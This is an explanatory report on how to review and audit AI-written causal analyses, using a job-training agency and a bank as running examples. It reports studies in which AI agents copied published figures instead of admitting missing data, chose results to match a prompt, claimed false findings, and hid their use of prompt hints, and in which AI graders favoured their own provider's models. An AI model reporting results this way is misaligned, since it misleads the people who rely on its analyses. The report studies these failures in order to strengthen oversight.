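Careful review is worthwhile because it cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, but one approved report in ten is still wrong. Overloaded review barely improves on no review. The number of wrong reports approved also depends on volume. If the agency goes from 100 reports a year to 300 and detection falls to 30%, that number rises from 8 to 42.

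The lower detection rate may be more realistic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which human peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers inserted into manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little.

*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why busy reviewers check less. A reviewer weighs the cost of letting an error through, K, against the cost of additional review, θ, which rises as the queue grows. If π is the perceived chance that a draft contains an error, and κ is the speed at which review finds errors, the best amount of review is

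r* = (1/κ) × max{0, log(κKπ/θ)}

The best amount is zero whenever π is below θ/(κK). If that threshold starts at 10% and a longer queue doubles θ, the threshold rises to 20%, and the reviewer will pass any draft with a lower chance of error without reading it. In the agency's case, that would include the average report. Adding reviewers or reducing the number of reports would change this calculation, but reminders to be careful won't.

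Better AI analysts would make fewer errors, but they would also make the reviewer's rejections harder to defend. If only 5 of 100 reports were wrong and detection were back at 60%, about 2% of approved reports would be wrong. But the reviewer would reject 3 wrong reports and 9 or 10 sound ones, so roughly three-quarters of the rejections would be mistakes. The reviewer will soon have to defend that record to the programme's managers, and so most needs protection from penalties when the AI analyst is usually right.

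### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers do not get tired, and an agency can run them on every report. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The missing breakdown by work history in the 23-point report was also an omission.

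*To Err Is Human* (2025) counted false alarms, which Litvak did not, for an AI tool that looks for errors in AI research papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the tool reported (83%). The tool also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted, the same detection rate as the unhurried reviewer in the example above.

An AI reviewer should also recognize when nobody could have produced a result from the data supplied. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. Most tasks ask an AI agent to run a paper's code and report a result. In ten of them the necessary data are missing, and the correct answer is "No Data". Each agent attempted these ten tasks three times under three conditions:

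| What the agent received | Claude Code, correct | Codex, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When they had the paper, the agents sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. In the confirmatory prompt, a supposed principal investigator who wanted to report uncertainty transparently asked the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the paper.

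Alizadeh and colleagues describe the prompt as harmful to both agents, but it clearly reduced detection only for Codex, which gave nine fewer correct answers. For Claude Code, they compare the 70% it scored with the prompt to the 100% it scored without the paper. Claude Code did slightly better with the prompt than when it had the paper and no such prompt, by two answers out of 30, so its decline came from seeing the published result.

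Overall scores would have hidden the problem, because Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks rose from 65.4% with the paper to 74.1% with the confirmatory prompt added, partly because it gave up less often. The ten tasks test only whether an agent notices missing data, not whether it would notice that an estimate is wrong because the analysis left out a confounder.

### Why reviewers that share a model share errors

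If the AI analyst left out work history because its training made it bad at judging when to adjust for such variables, a reviewer running on the same model will probably miss the omission. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in models that graded other models' answers. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake, and it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own provider. In the earlier example, the reviewer might catch 60% of errors in general but far fewer of the errors this AI analyst makes.

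Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of ten AI judges is worth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ, the panel carries as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For ten judges this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches their result. However many judges the panel adds, the figure can't exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

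Using another provider's model as the reviewer helps, but does not make its errors independent of the first model's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of AI judge from different vendors. AI reviewers also cannot see information missing from the agency's file.

This is compatible with Litvak's finding that several systems together caught 93 errors when the best one caught 71. In that test, an error counted as caught if any one system found it, whereas a panel that votes can overrule the only member that noticed. An agency with several AI reviewers should therefore collect their objections and have a person look into each one, instead of counting how many approve. This takes staff time, because the false alarms will add up too.

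### Three ways to organize review

In a blind re-analysis, a second analyst receives the question and the records but not the first result. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler et al., 2026) tested AI agents that likewise could not see the original papers' code or results. The SocSci-Repro-Bench results are a good reason for this precaution. Blind re-analysis takes few resources and is good at exposing coding mistakes and unusual results, but the second analyst may repeat the first one's error, particularly if both use the same model.

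The reviewer could instead review fewer reports more deeply. Suppose the reviewer has 100 hours for the 100 reports. An hour on each might catch 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Ten hours on each of ten randomly chosen reports would catch about two at most, so sampling stops fewer errors directly. But the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one wrong report, and a thorough review can reveal why it is wrong. If the reviewer finds that the AI analyst ignored work history, the agency can go back to every report with the same fault. Any report behind a large or irreversible decision should get a deep review, whether or not it is in the sample.

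The sample should include reports that AI reviewers have passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food assistance programme. Under AI-only review, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target fell from 21 to 17 when AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them. When the simulation added ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

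An agency can also add reports with known errors to the queue, which would measure its reviewers' detection rate and might keep them alert. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but any gain in alertness seems to fade quickly.

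The remaining option is to review the design before anyone sees a result. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with the HLER system. People had to approve the research question, the identification strategy and publication, while fixed programs handled the data and estimation. Critical failures occurred in 16 of 100 runs, compared with 72 of 100 when the same model worked without these constraints. The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, with population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which, like an agency's internal records, probably featured little in the model's training.

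The 16% figure makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because a justified refusal by a human reviewer did not count as a failure, and 35% of the constrained runs still lacked a credible identification strategy. A smaller follow-up suggested that human approval and fixed computation each helped. Research on automation bias also supports the order of events. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. Before opening the report, the agency's statistician could write down which differences between trainees and others matter.

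The three faults from the previous section show where each method works:

| | Wrong design (23 points) | Selected result (11 points) | Another population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-analysis | Catches it if the second analyst adjusts for work history | Usually catches it, because few plausible analyses give 11 | Misses it, because the analysis is sound |
| Deep review of a sample | Catches it if the report is in the sample | Catches it if the reviewer also gets the full log | Catches it if the reviewer also sees who will fill the places |
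| Design review before results | Catches it if someone asks how people got their places | Prevents it if the agency then keeps to the plan | Catches it if someone compares the plan with the final decision |

For a decision as large as the expansion, the agency should start with the design review, because caseworkers can contribute to it and nobody yet has a preferred result to defend. A blind re-analysis can follow at little cost. An official could undermine the design review by running an AI analyst 100 times in private and submitting the specification that gave the best result as a plan. The evaluation unit can prevent this by withholding the employment outcomes until it has approved the design.

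## Records needed to reconstruct an AI analysis

Two years after the agency expanded its training programme, employment has risen much less than expected, and the audit office wants to know why the director relied on an estimate of 11 points. Since the analysis, the employee who ran it has left, the vendor has switched to a newer AI model, and staff have corrected thousands of employment records, so the audit office has to rely on what people and software recorded at the time.

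The final report is a poor substitute for those records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could spot four kinds of flaw in research by automated systems. The auditor did about as well as chance with only the finished paper. It did much better on all four flaws, including selection of results after the fact, when it had the logs and code, because it could compare the reported finding with everything the system had tried.

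### Questions and the records that answer them

The audit office's questions determine what the agency needs to keep:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the agency want to know? | The question as first posed, with its date and author |
| What result would have stopped the expansion? | The threshold and the definition of "finding work", written before any analysis |
| Which data did the AI analyst use? | A frozen copy of the file, with a version number |
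| Which AI system did the work? | The model's exact version, its settings and the software around it |
| What did the agency ask for? | Every prompt in full, including follow-up requests and any text the vendor's product added |
| What else did the AI analyst try? | Every specification, including failed and abandoned runs |
| How did it get 11 points? | The code and raw output of each run |
| Did anyone change the report? | All drafts, with the author of each edit |
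| Did anyone object? | Each objection and the reply to it |
| Who decided, and why? | The approval, with its reasons and conditions |
| Did the programme work? | Later outcomes for new trainees and a comparison group |

The model's version can be hard to record. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested AI agents that look for patterns in share returns. OpenAI supplied two of the models only under undated names, so the model behind each name may change. A template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore also asks for the version of the provider's interface and the date of access.

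Approvals and objections are often recorded only in email threads. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose putting them in the same log as the technical events. They define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links what a system did to the people who authorized it. Each approval, or waiver that lets someone skip a normal check, gets its own entry with the decision owner, the reasons and the scope.

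### A sample record

For the 11-point estimate, a shortened record might look like this:

| Entry | Date | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Head of programme | Will 1,000 more places raise the share of people in any paid job after six months? Expand if the effect exceeds 10 points |
| 2 | 3 March | Software | Frozen data file, version 4, 2,000 people |
| 3 | 4 March, 10:02 | Software | Employee's prompt, model version, settings |
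| 4 | 4 March, 10:17 | Software | Run 1: any job, adjusted for work history. Effect: 5 points. Code and output attached |
| 5–103 | 4–5 March | Software | Runs 2–100, with 12 further prompts. Effects from −2 to 11 points; three runs reach 11 |
| 104 | 5 March | Employee | Chooses run 63: jobs lasting at least three months. Effect: 11 points. Reason: "most meaningful outcome" |
| 105 | 6 March | Software | Employee deletes "other definitions gave lower estimates" from the draft |
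| 106 | 9 March | Statistician | Objects that the outcome differs from entry 1. No reply |
| 107 | 10 March | Director | Approves the expansion because the effect exceeds 10 points |
| 108 | Two years later | Performance manager | New trainees are 4 points more likely to have a job than similar people who did not train |

An investigator could find the problem in a few minutes. The agency asked about any paid job, got an answer of 5 points, and then acted on a different outcome.

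Entries 3 to 103 deserve more trust than the reason given in entry 104, because software wrote them during the work, while the reason is only the employee's word. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a sample record for a fictional share purchase by an AI trading agent. The record labels each field with the kind of evidence behind it, such as an internal log, a repeat run or a broker's confirmation. Only the agent's stated rationale and confidence rest on its own account, and the paper treats them as a claim to test.

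A review of research on AI trading agents checked whether studies recorded five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Most of these systems are research prototypes, so companies that trade real money may keep better records.

A record like the agency's has to let someone do three separate things: recompute the result, reconstruct the process that led to it, and justify the choice to rely on it.

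### Recomputing the result

The audit office recomputes the 11 points by running the stored code for run 63 on version 4 of the data file. If the result is 11, the agency reported that calculation correctly.

Organizations need to keep more than the prompt, even though this costs more, because running the prompt again may not reproduce the original analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* had six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. It ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompting style and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Even at temperature zero, identical settings sometimes produced different estimates.

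The estimates differed mainly because of data preparation. The instructions did not specify how to sort the records, which of two tied records came first, or what to do when a department's name was missing. The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign. Most were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the human analysis, but a few could have led to a different conclusion. The prompt format also mattered. Gemini Flash 3 finished every analysis when it received the whole task in one prompt and none when it received the task in five, because a file-location error in the second step stopped all later steps.

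These models could not run their code and fix errors, which may have made their results vary more. Liu used newer agents that could run code, but two runs of the same agent on the same data still reached different verdicts 12 to 20% of the time, depending on the model. If the audit office reran the agency's prompt and got 6 points, it would not know whether the agency had misreported its result or the AI analyst had made different choices. Liu's replication package avoids this problem because its scripts rebuild the published tables from stored transcripts without calling the models again.

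Stored code can also stop working. Claude Code completed 93.4% of reproduction tasks correctly and Codex 62.1% when given the data and code from 54 published papers. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the main barrier may be the brittle software environment the code runs in, not the code's logic. The agency should save the versions of its statistical software or, better, a copy of the whole environment. If the code is missing, someone has to work out from the report which variables the AI analyst used and write a new program. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that an AI model given this job may make coding errors or unsupported assumptions about the data.

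The records also need to include a frozen copy of the data the agent originally received. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent on live data that has since changed answers a different question from rerunning it on the original data.

### Reconstructing the process

Run 63 would pass the recomputation test even if the agency had thrown away the other 99 runs. To find those, the audit office needs what Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call auditability. They use three related terms:

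- Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility if it did not.
- Auditability is the property of a system that makes this possible, because the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence.
- Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence.

They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true under their definition of accountability but not under Bovens's, which treats it as a relationship between people and a forum. The audit office can summon a director who kept no records and criticize the director for not keeping them. But without those records, the office cannot find out whether the 11 points came from one analysis or a hundred.

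Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, a set of six questions that anyone who offers an agent system should answer. For its AI analyst, the agency might fill in the card like this:

| Question | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every prompt, file access, code run and output |
| Which phases of the work does the record cover? | All runs, including failures and retries, then review and approval; not conversations in meetings |
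| Which rules can someone check from the record? | The threshold must predate the first run; the director may not approve while an objection is open |
| Whom can the record link to each action? | The employee, the reviewer and the director; not a manager who asked for "another look" |
| What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, with a daily copy of the latest hash at the audit office |
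| What happens if logs are missing? | The agency treats the analysis as unverified and repeats it |

For each rule in the third row, the agency complied, it did not, or the record is too incomplete to tell. A single missing field can lead to the last outcome. If the log does not show when the head of the programme set the threshold, nobody can tell whether it was set before the results came in, even if the log contains thousands of other events.

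The evidence for this framework is still limited. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, which are only an indirect sign of poor records. They built all the tools they tested, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets a standard with three levels. At the first, an outsider can put the steps of a run in order. At the second, the outsider can change one step and replay the rest with the same random draws to test whether that step made the difference. The third adds requirements that help the findings survive a challenge, such as keeping execution logs for as long as the technical documentation. Replay also requires a record of the hardware and software used, because temperature zero and a fixed random seed do not guarantee the same output on a different system.

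Nobody has yet tried to comply with Mahale's specification. Replay can also mislead. In a simple simulated chain of four steps, the most important step appeared to have no effect in about one run in ten because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Most agencies could stop at the lowest level if they also keep the code. To fault the 23-point report, the audit office needs to see that the analysis ignored work history, but not which step inside the AI analyst caused the omission.

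### Append-only logs and hash chains

Someone at the agency might want to change the record once the audit office starts asking questions. An append-only log makes this harder because people can add entries, including corrections, but cannot alter or delete old ones. Software enforces this rule, and an administrator may be able to get around it.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The log calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

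fingerprint of entry 5 = H(text of entry 5, fingerprint of entry 4)

If the employee changes entry 4 from 5 points to 12, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches its text. If the employee replaces that fingerprint too, entry 5 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 4 onwards, and the altered log will pass the check. The employee could also cut off the last few entries without breaking the chain. Checking the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log only if an outsider holds a later fingerprint for comparison. Ojewale and colleagues leave out this condition when they describe the check, though they do suggest lodging fingerprints with an external timestamping service. The agency could get the same protection by emailing its latest fingerprint to the audit office every evening.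 Digital signatures add evidence of whose key approved each entry. None of this takes much computing. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action and writing a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

A perfect chain cannot prove that an entry is true. If the employee falsely writes that caseworkers chose trainees by lottery, the chain will preserve that statement. It also cannot prove that the log is complete, because unlogged work has no fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues add that a log establishes the order of events, not their causes. The log shows that the statistician objected a day before the approval, but not whether the director read the objection.

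### Justifying the choice

The 23-point estimate could pass both of the other tests if the code still ran and the log was complete, but the agency could not defend an analysis that ignored work history. An agency that lost its code might still have had sound reasons for its decision, although it would struggle to prove that its figures were right.

How well a reason justifies a choice in the analysis depends heavily on when someone wrote it down. The employee counted only lasting jobs because they were the "most meaningful outcome", which is a reasonable argument, but made it after seeing 100 results. If the head of the programme had specified lasting jobs on 2 March, the choice would need no further defence.

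Preregistration makes this timing verifiable. Before seeing any results, the analyst deposits a dated plan with an outside body, stating the question, the data, the method and the rule for interpreting the answer. For AI analysts, the interpretation rule matters a great deal. Liu gave four agents 110 simulated series of share returns that contained no predictable pattern. The agents reported that they could beat a simple benchmark in 16 to 44% of cases, while a conventional test found a pattern in 8%. Liu then told three of them to report success only if the evidence passed the 5% significance level after accounting for every specification they had tried. The agents' false alarms almost disappeared, but they also missed many weak patterns that were real:

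| Model | False alarms without the rule | With the rule | Real patterns detected without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

An agency that adopts a strict rule may therefore reject a programme that works, and it should decide beforehand whether that would be worse than accepting one that doesn't. Liu's instruction also left each agent to choose its own test. Liu suggests that a person could instead apply a fixed rule to data the agent has never seen. The agency could do this with the next group of job-seekers, but when Liu tried this approach, the fixed rule detected only about a quarter of the real patterns.

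#### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration protects best when the data do not exist yet. A researcher who uses an AI model to label data can try many prompts in private and then preregister the one that gave the desired answer. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
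2. Preregister the prompts, settings and analysis, along with precise criteria for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the procedure on that model and report the result.

A researcher cannot tune a prompt to a model that only its developer can use. Thomas and colleagues tested whether false findings from one model would recur on the next, using two tasks with known answers. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which they presumably were not, and compared people's food diaries on two consecutive days, when the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories. Set-ups that produced a false finding on one model did not produce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. The researchers then preregistered their own experiment, and 6 of 7 false findings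 disappeared on the next model. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

The success rates partly reflect a low threshold for a false finding. In the diary task, a model needed to pick the second day in only 53% of 100 pairs, and a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Many of these findings may have been luck, and any new measurement would tend to remove them. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction.

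The agency could use this method if an AI model read caseworkers' notes to decide who had found lasting work, since an official could otherwise adjust the prompt until enough trainees qualified. It would not help with run 63, because any future model that runs the same code on the same file will get 11 points again.

### What the records can miss

For an investigator, the prompt, the code and the order of the runs are more reliable evidence than the written reasoning that an AI analyst's log often includes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Some wrote that they saw no hint while using it, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model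 needs it to do the task. An AI analyst probably does not need to write out why it chose to measure lasting jobs rather than any job, so its explanation of that choice is weak evidence.

An employee can copy the file to a personal account and run 100 analyses that never reach the log. The agency can make this harder by keeping employment outcomes on a system that records every use and blocks downloads. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a statistical check on selection by the agent itself. The investigator reruns the agent on many random subsets of the data and estimates how much more likely it is to report an analysis when the result looks favourable. If the AI analyst switched its outcome measure to lasting jobs mainly in subsets where that outcome cleared the threshold, the audit office would have good evidence of selection. The method can also correct the reported statistics,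 but it cannot detect whether a person picked one of 100 finished reports outside the system.

Other records exist but belong to someone else or expire too early. The vendor may hold the instructions its product added to the employee's prompt. Mahale recommends a shared identifier for each run and a written statement of who holds which part of that run's record. If the vendor kept its logs only for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act, they would have been gone when the audit office asked about the 11 points two years later.

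Keeping everything is also risky for job-seekers, whose work histories and health problems may appear in prompts and outputs. An append-only log is a bad place for such details because nobody can remove them later. The agency can store personal data separately under tight access controls, and put only a fingerprint of the data and a pointer to it in the log. It could then delete the data when the law requires, but could no longer recompute the result. Nian and colleagues acknowledge they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed audit records with data protection.

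The agency may also prefer not to know. The Robodebt briefing that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015 later became evidence against him, and a cautious official could conclude that giving warnings by telephone is safer. Complete logs can also make employees nervous, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using them to justify surveillance of workers. Running 100 analyses is not misconduct, and it can be good practice if the report discloses them. If managers punish employees for long logs, employees will experiment outside the logged system.

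The audit office could change these incentives by assuming that someone selected the 11 points from several results whenever the agency cannot establish how many analyses it ran. This would sometimes be unfair to an employee who ran a single analysis and kept no record of it, but that employee could have avoided the problem by leaving the log on.

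## Model risk management in banks

The employment agency would have to devise most of these checks itself. Large banks have had similar checks for years, because they rely on models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to set aside for losses and which payments look fraudulent. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. To manage it, a bank keeps track of its models, tests them and limits what people may use them for. US regulators set out a full system for this in 2011 and rewrote it in April 2026. The new version does not cover generative AI, the kind of AI that writes causal reports.

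### The life of a model

Suppose a bank sends some borrowers a text message before each loan payment is due. An analysis estimates that these reminders cut the default rate, the share of customers who stop repaying, from 6% to 4%. The bank now wants to send them to all 100,000 of its personal-loan customers. If it treats the analysis as a model, the work goes through seven stages:

| Stage | What the bank does | The reminder analysis |
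|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every model in use or under development | Staff record the analysis, its owner, its data and the decision it supports |
| Materiality rating | Judges how much depends on the model | A risk manager rates it high because it affects 100,000 loans |
| Development | States the purpose, then chooses data, assumptions and method | The analyst writes down that the bank wants the effect of reminders, not a forecast of defaults |
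| Validation | Tests whether the model works as intended, and where it stops working | A validator asks why some customers got no reminders |
| Approval | Allows a particular use, with limits | The head of lending approves it for personal loans but not for mortgages |
| Monitoring | Checks performance after the model is in use | Staff track defaults with and without reminders |
| Internal audit | Examines whether everyone else did their job | An auditor checks that validation came before the first messages |

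The stages form a cycle because poor results in monitoring send a model back to development, and a new use should too. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the current US text, warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. The employment agency's director misapplied an estimate for people without recent work by using it for people who had worked recently.

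The materiality rating determines how much effort the later stages involve. It combines the model's purpose with exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement usually ranks above one that does not. A bank may only need to list a model it rates immaterial and watch for signs that the model is becoming more important.

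An AI-written report can easily escape scrutiny when a bank puts it to a new use. An employee might ask an AI analyst about the effect of payment reminders when no decision depends on the answer. Six months later, a committee might cite the AI's estimate to justify setting aside less money for bad loans. Nobody will have rated the report's risk again unless someone was monitoring for new uses.

Regulators also want banks to consider their models together, since several may depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. For example, if one AI model wrote 50 of a bank's analyses and tends to leave out necessary controls, all 50 estimates may be wrong for the same reason. A validator who assessed each analysis separately would underestimate the combined risk.

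Banks normally validate a model before first using it. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation, regulators suggest telling users about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They also use outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what later happened. Back-testing, a common form of outcomes analysis, checks a model's predictions against known results.

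### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 gave banks a common vocabulary for model risk, and its influence spread well beyond the United States.

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2, attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew several older documents, including an examiners' handbook and 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The OCC's news release (2026) presented the change as part of its efforts to reduce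 unnecessary burden on banks.

The new text defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, like that done in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory.

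The agencies also define model risk more narrowly than before, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Their 2011 definition did not include the word "financial". If a bank wrongly turns down creditworthy applicants because of a model but still makes a profit, the new definition arguably misses the harm to those applicants. Other laws protect borrowers, but a validator who takes the definition literally might not look for that harm.

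The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Size is a reasonable guide to how much damage a bank's models could do to the financial system, but a poor one to how well the bank can judge an AI product it has bought. Small banks usually have fewer people who can evaluate such products.

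SR 11-7 was also guidance and not law, but the new text states more explicitly that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. In Bovens's terms, supervisors remain a forum, but departing from the guidance has no consequence in itself.

The most important change for AI-written analysis is in the third footnote, where the agencies call generative AI and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Agentic AI systems take actions as well as produce text. The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. The agencies leave each bank to use its own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes.

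### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is critical analysis by experts with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator who lacks competence may check the arithmetic of the reminder analysis but miss that the two groups of customers differ. A validator whose bonus depends on growth in lending has a reason not to look closely. A validator without standing can raise a sound objection that the head of lending ignores, as Australian officials ignored the compliance officer who objected to Robodebt.

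The 2026 guidance keeps all three conditions, but the agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk management. This makes sense for a small bank that can't afford a separate validation department. It also gives a lending team more room to review its own work and call the review rigorous.

An AI reviewer can contribute some of the competence a review needs. Its independence is doubtful if it runs on the same model as the AI analyst. It also has no standing, because it cannot stop the bank from sending the reminders, so a person who can stop them has to take up its objections.

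One way to judge whether challenge is effective is to count the model changes that result from it. If a bank's validators examined 200 models in a year and required no changes, either the developers were exceptionally good or the validators had little influence.

#### Models from vendors

Most banks will buy an AI analyst instead of building one. The agencies accept that a vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methodology, but they still want the bank to validate the product or have an outsider do it. The bank should understand the product's design and development data, monitor its performance, and document any changes it makes to suit its own business.

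A bank could partly test an AI analyst by giving it past questions that the bank has already answered with experiments. If the analyst's answers are close to the experimental results on, say, 30 earlier marketing trials, that is useful evidence that it will do well on another marketing question. It is weaker evidence about reminders, where the reasons some customers went untreated may be different. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor switches to a new underlying model, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes.

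### Whether an AI-written causal report is a model

The 2026 definition applies differently to the AI analyst, the calculation it runs and the report it writes. The footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models, so it excludes the AI analyst, which is generative and usually agentic. The report is not a model because it is a document rather than a method. The calculation, however, may well be a model. If the AI analyst fits a regression to 100,000 loan records, that regression uses statistical theory to turn data into an estimate, whoever wrote the code. The footnote does not mention ordinary statistical models written by generative or agentic systems.

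On this reading, the guidance applies to some sources of a causal claim and not to others:

| Source of the claim that reminders work | Does the 2026 guidance apply? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers from memory | No, because it is generative AI |
| An AI tool summarizes published studies | No, for the same reason |
| Someone subtracts one default rate from another in a spreadsheet | Probably not, because it is simple arithmetic |
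| An AI analyst writes a regression that staff can rerun | Probably yes for the regression, no for the AI analyst |
| An employee writes the same regression | Yes, if it is complex enough |

The guidance therefore tends to cover the claims that a validator can check most easily and to miss the weakest ones. The employment agency got its 23 points by subtracting 41% from 64%, and a bank that made the same mistake could argue that it had not used a model.

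Banks could reasonably treat the AI analyst as a modeller instead of a model. The agencies recognize that a developer's judgement shapes a model's assumptions and methods, and validators deal with this by examining the developer's choices. They could examine an AI analyst's regression as if a new employee had written it. They would also need to see the specifications that the AI analyst tried and dropped.

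The number of analyses would make it difficult to validate each one individually. If a bank ran 100 a month, about as many as Netflix's tool does, and each took two working days to validate, it would need about ten full-time validators. The bank would have to rely heavily on its materiality ratings, validate the AI analyst's general performance once per version, and individually validate only the estimates that affect large decisions.

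Where the guidance does not apply, the bank still has to obey the law and avoid unsafe or unsound practices. It can also use voluntary resources. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes two of the six that the US Treasury planned, an AI lexicon and an AI risk management framework for financial services, both issued in February 2026. In April, the banking agencies said they would ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

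### Why back-testing cannot validate a causal claim

Many bankers trust back-testing because it compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes. Suppose a bank starts sending customers payment reminders, and an AI report predicts that 4% of the recipients will default. A year later, exactly 4% have defaulted, so the model passes the back-test. The head of lending concludes that the reminders work, but the back-test doesn't show how many of these customers would have defaulted without them.

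With Y(1) now standing for default with reminders and Y(0) for default without them, the claim that justified the policy was:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 4% − 6% = −2 percentage points

The back-test checks only the 4%, because the bank sent these customers reminders and could not observe what they would have done without them. The 6% came from earlier customers who had received no reminders, often because the bank had no working phone number for them. People who have lost touch with their bank may be more likely to default whether or not it texts them.

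Suppose the bank had randomly chosen 10,000 of its 100,000 customers to receive no reminders, and 4.1% of them had defaulted. The reminders would then have lowered the default rate by about 0.1 percentage points, one-twentieth of the estimate. For 100,000 customers, that is about 100 fewer defaults a year instead of 2,000. If a year of reminders costs $1.50 per customer and an average default costs the bank $500, the bank spends $150,000 to avoid $50,000 in losses, when it had expected to avoid $1 million.

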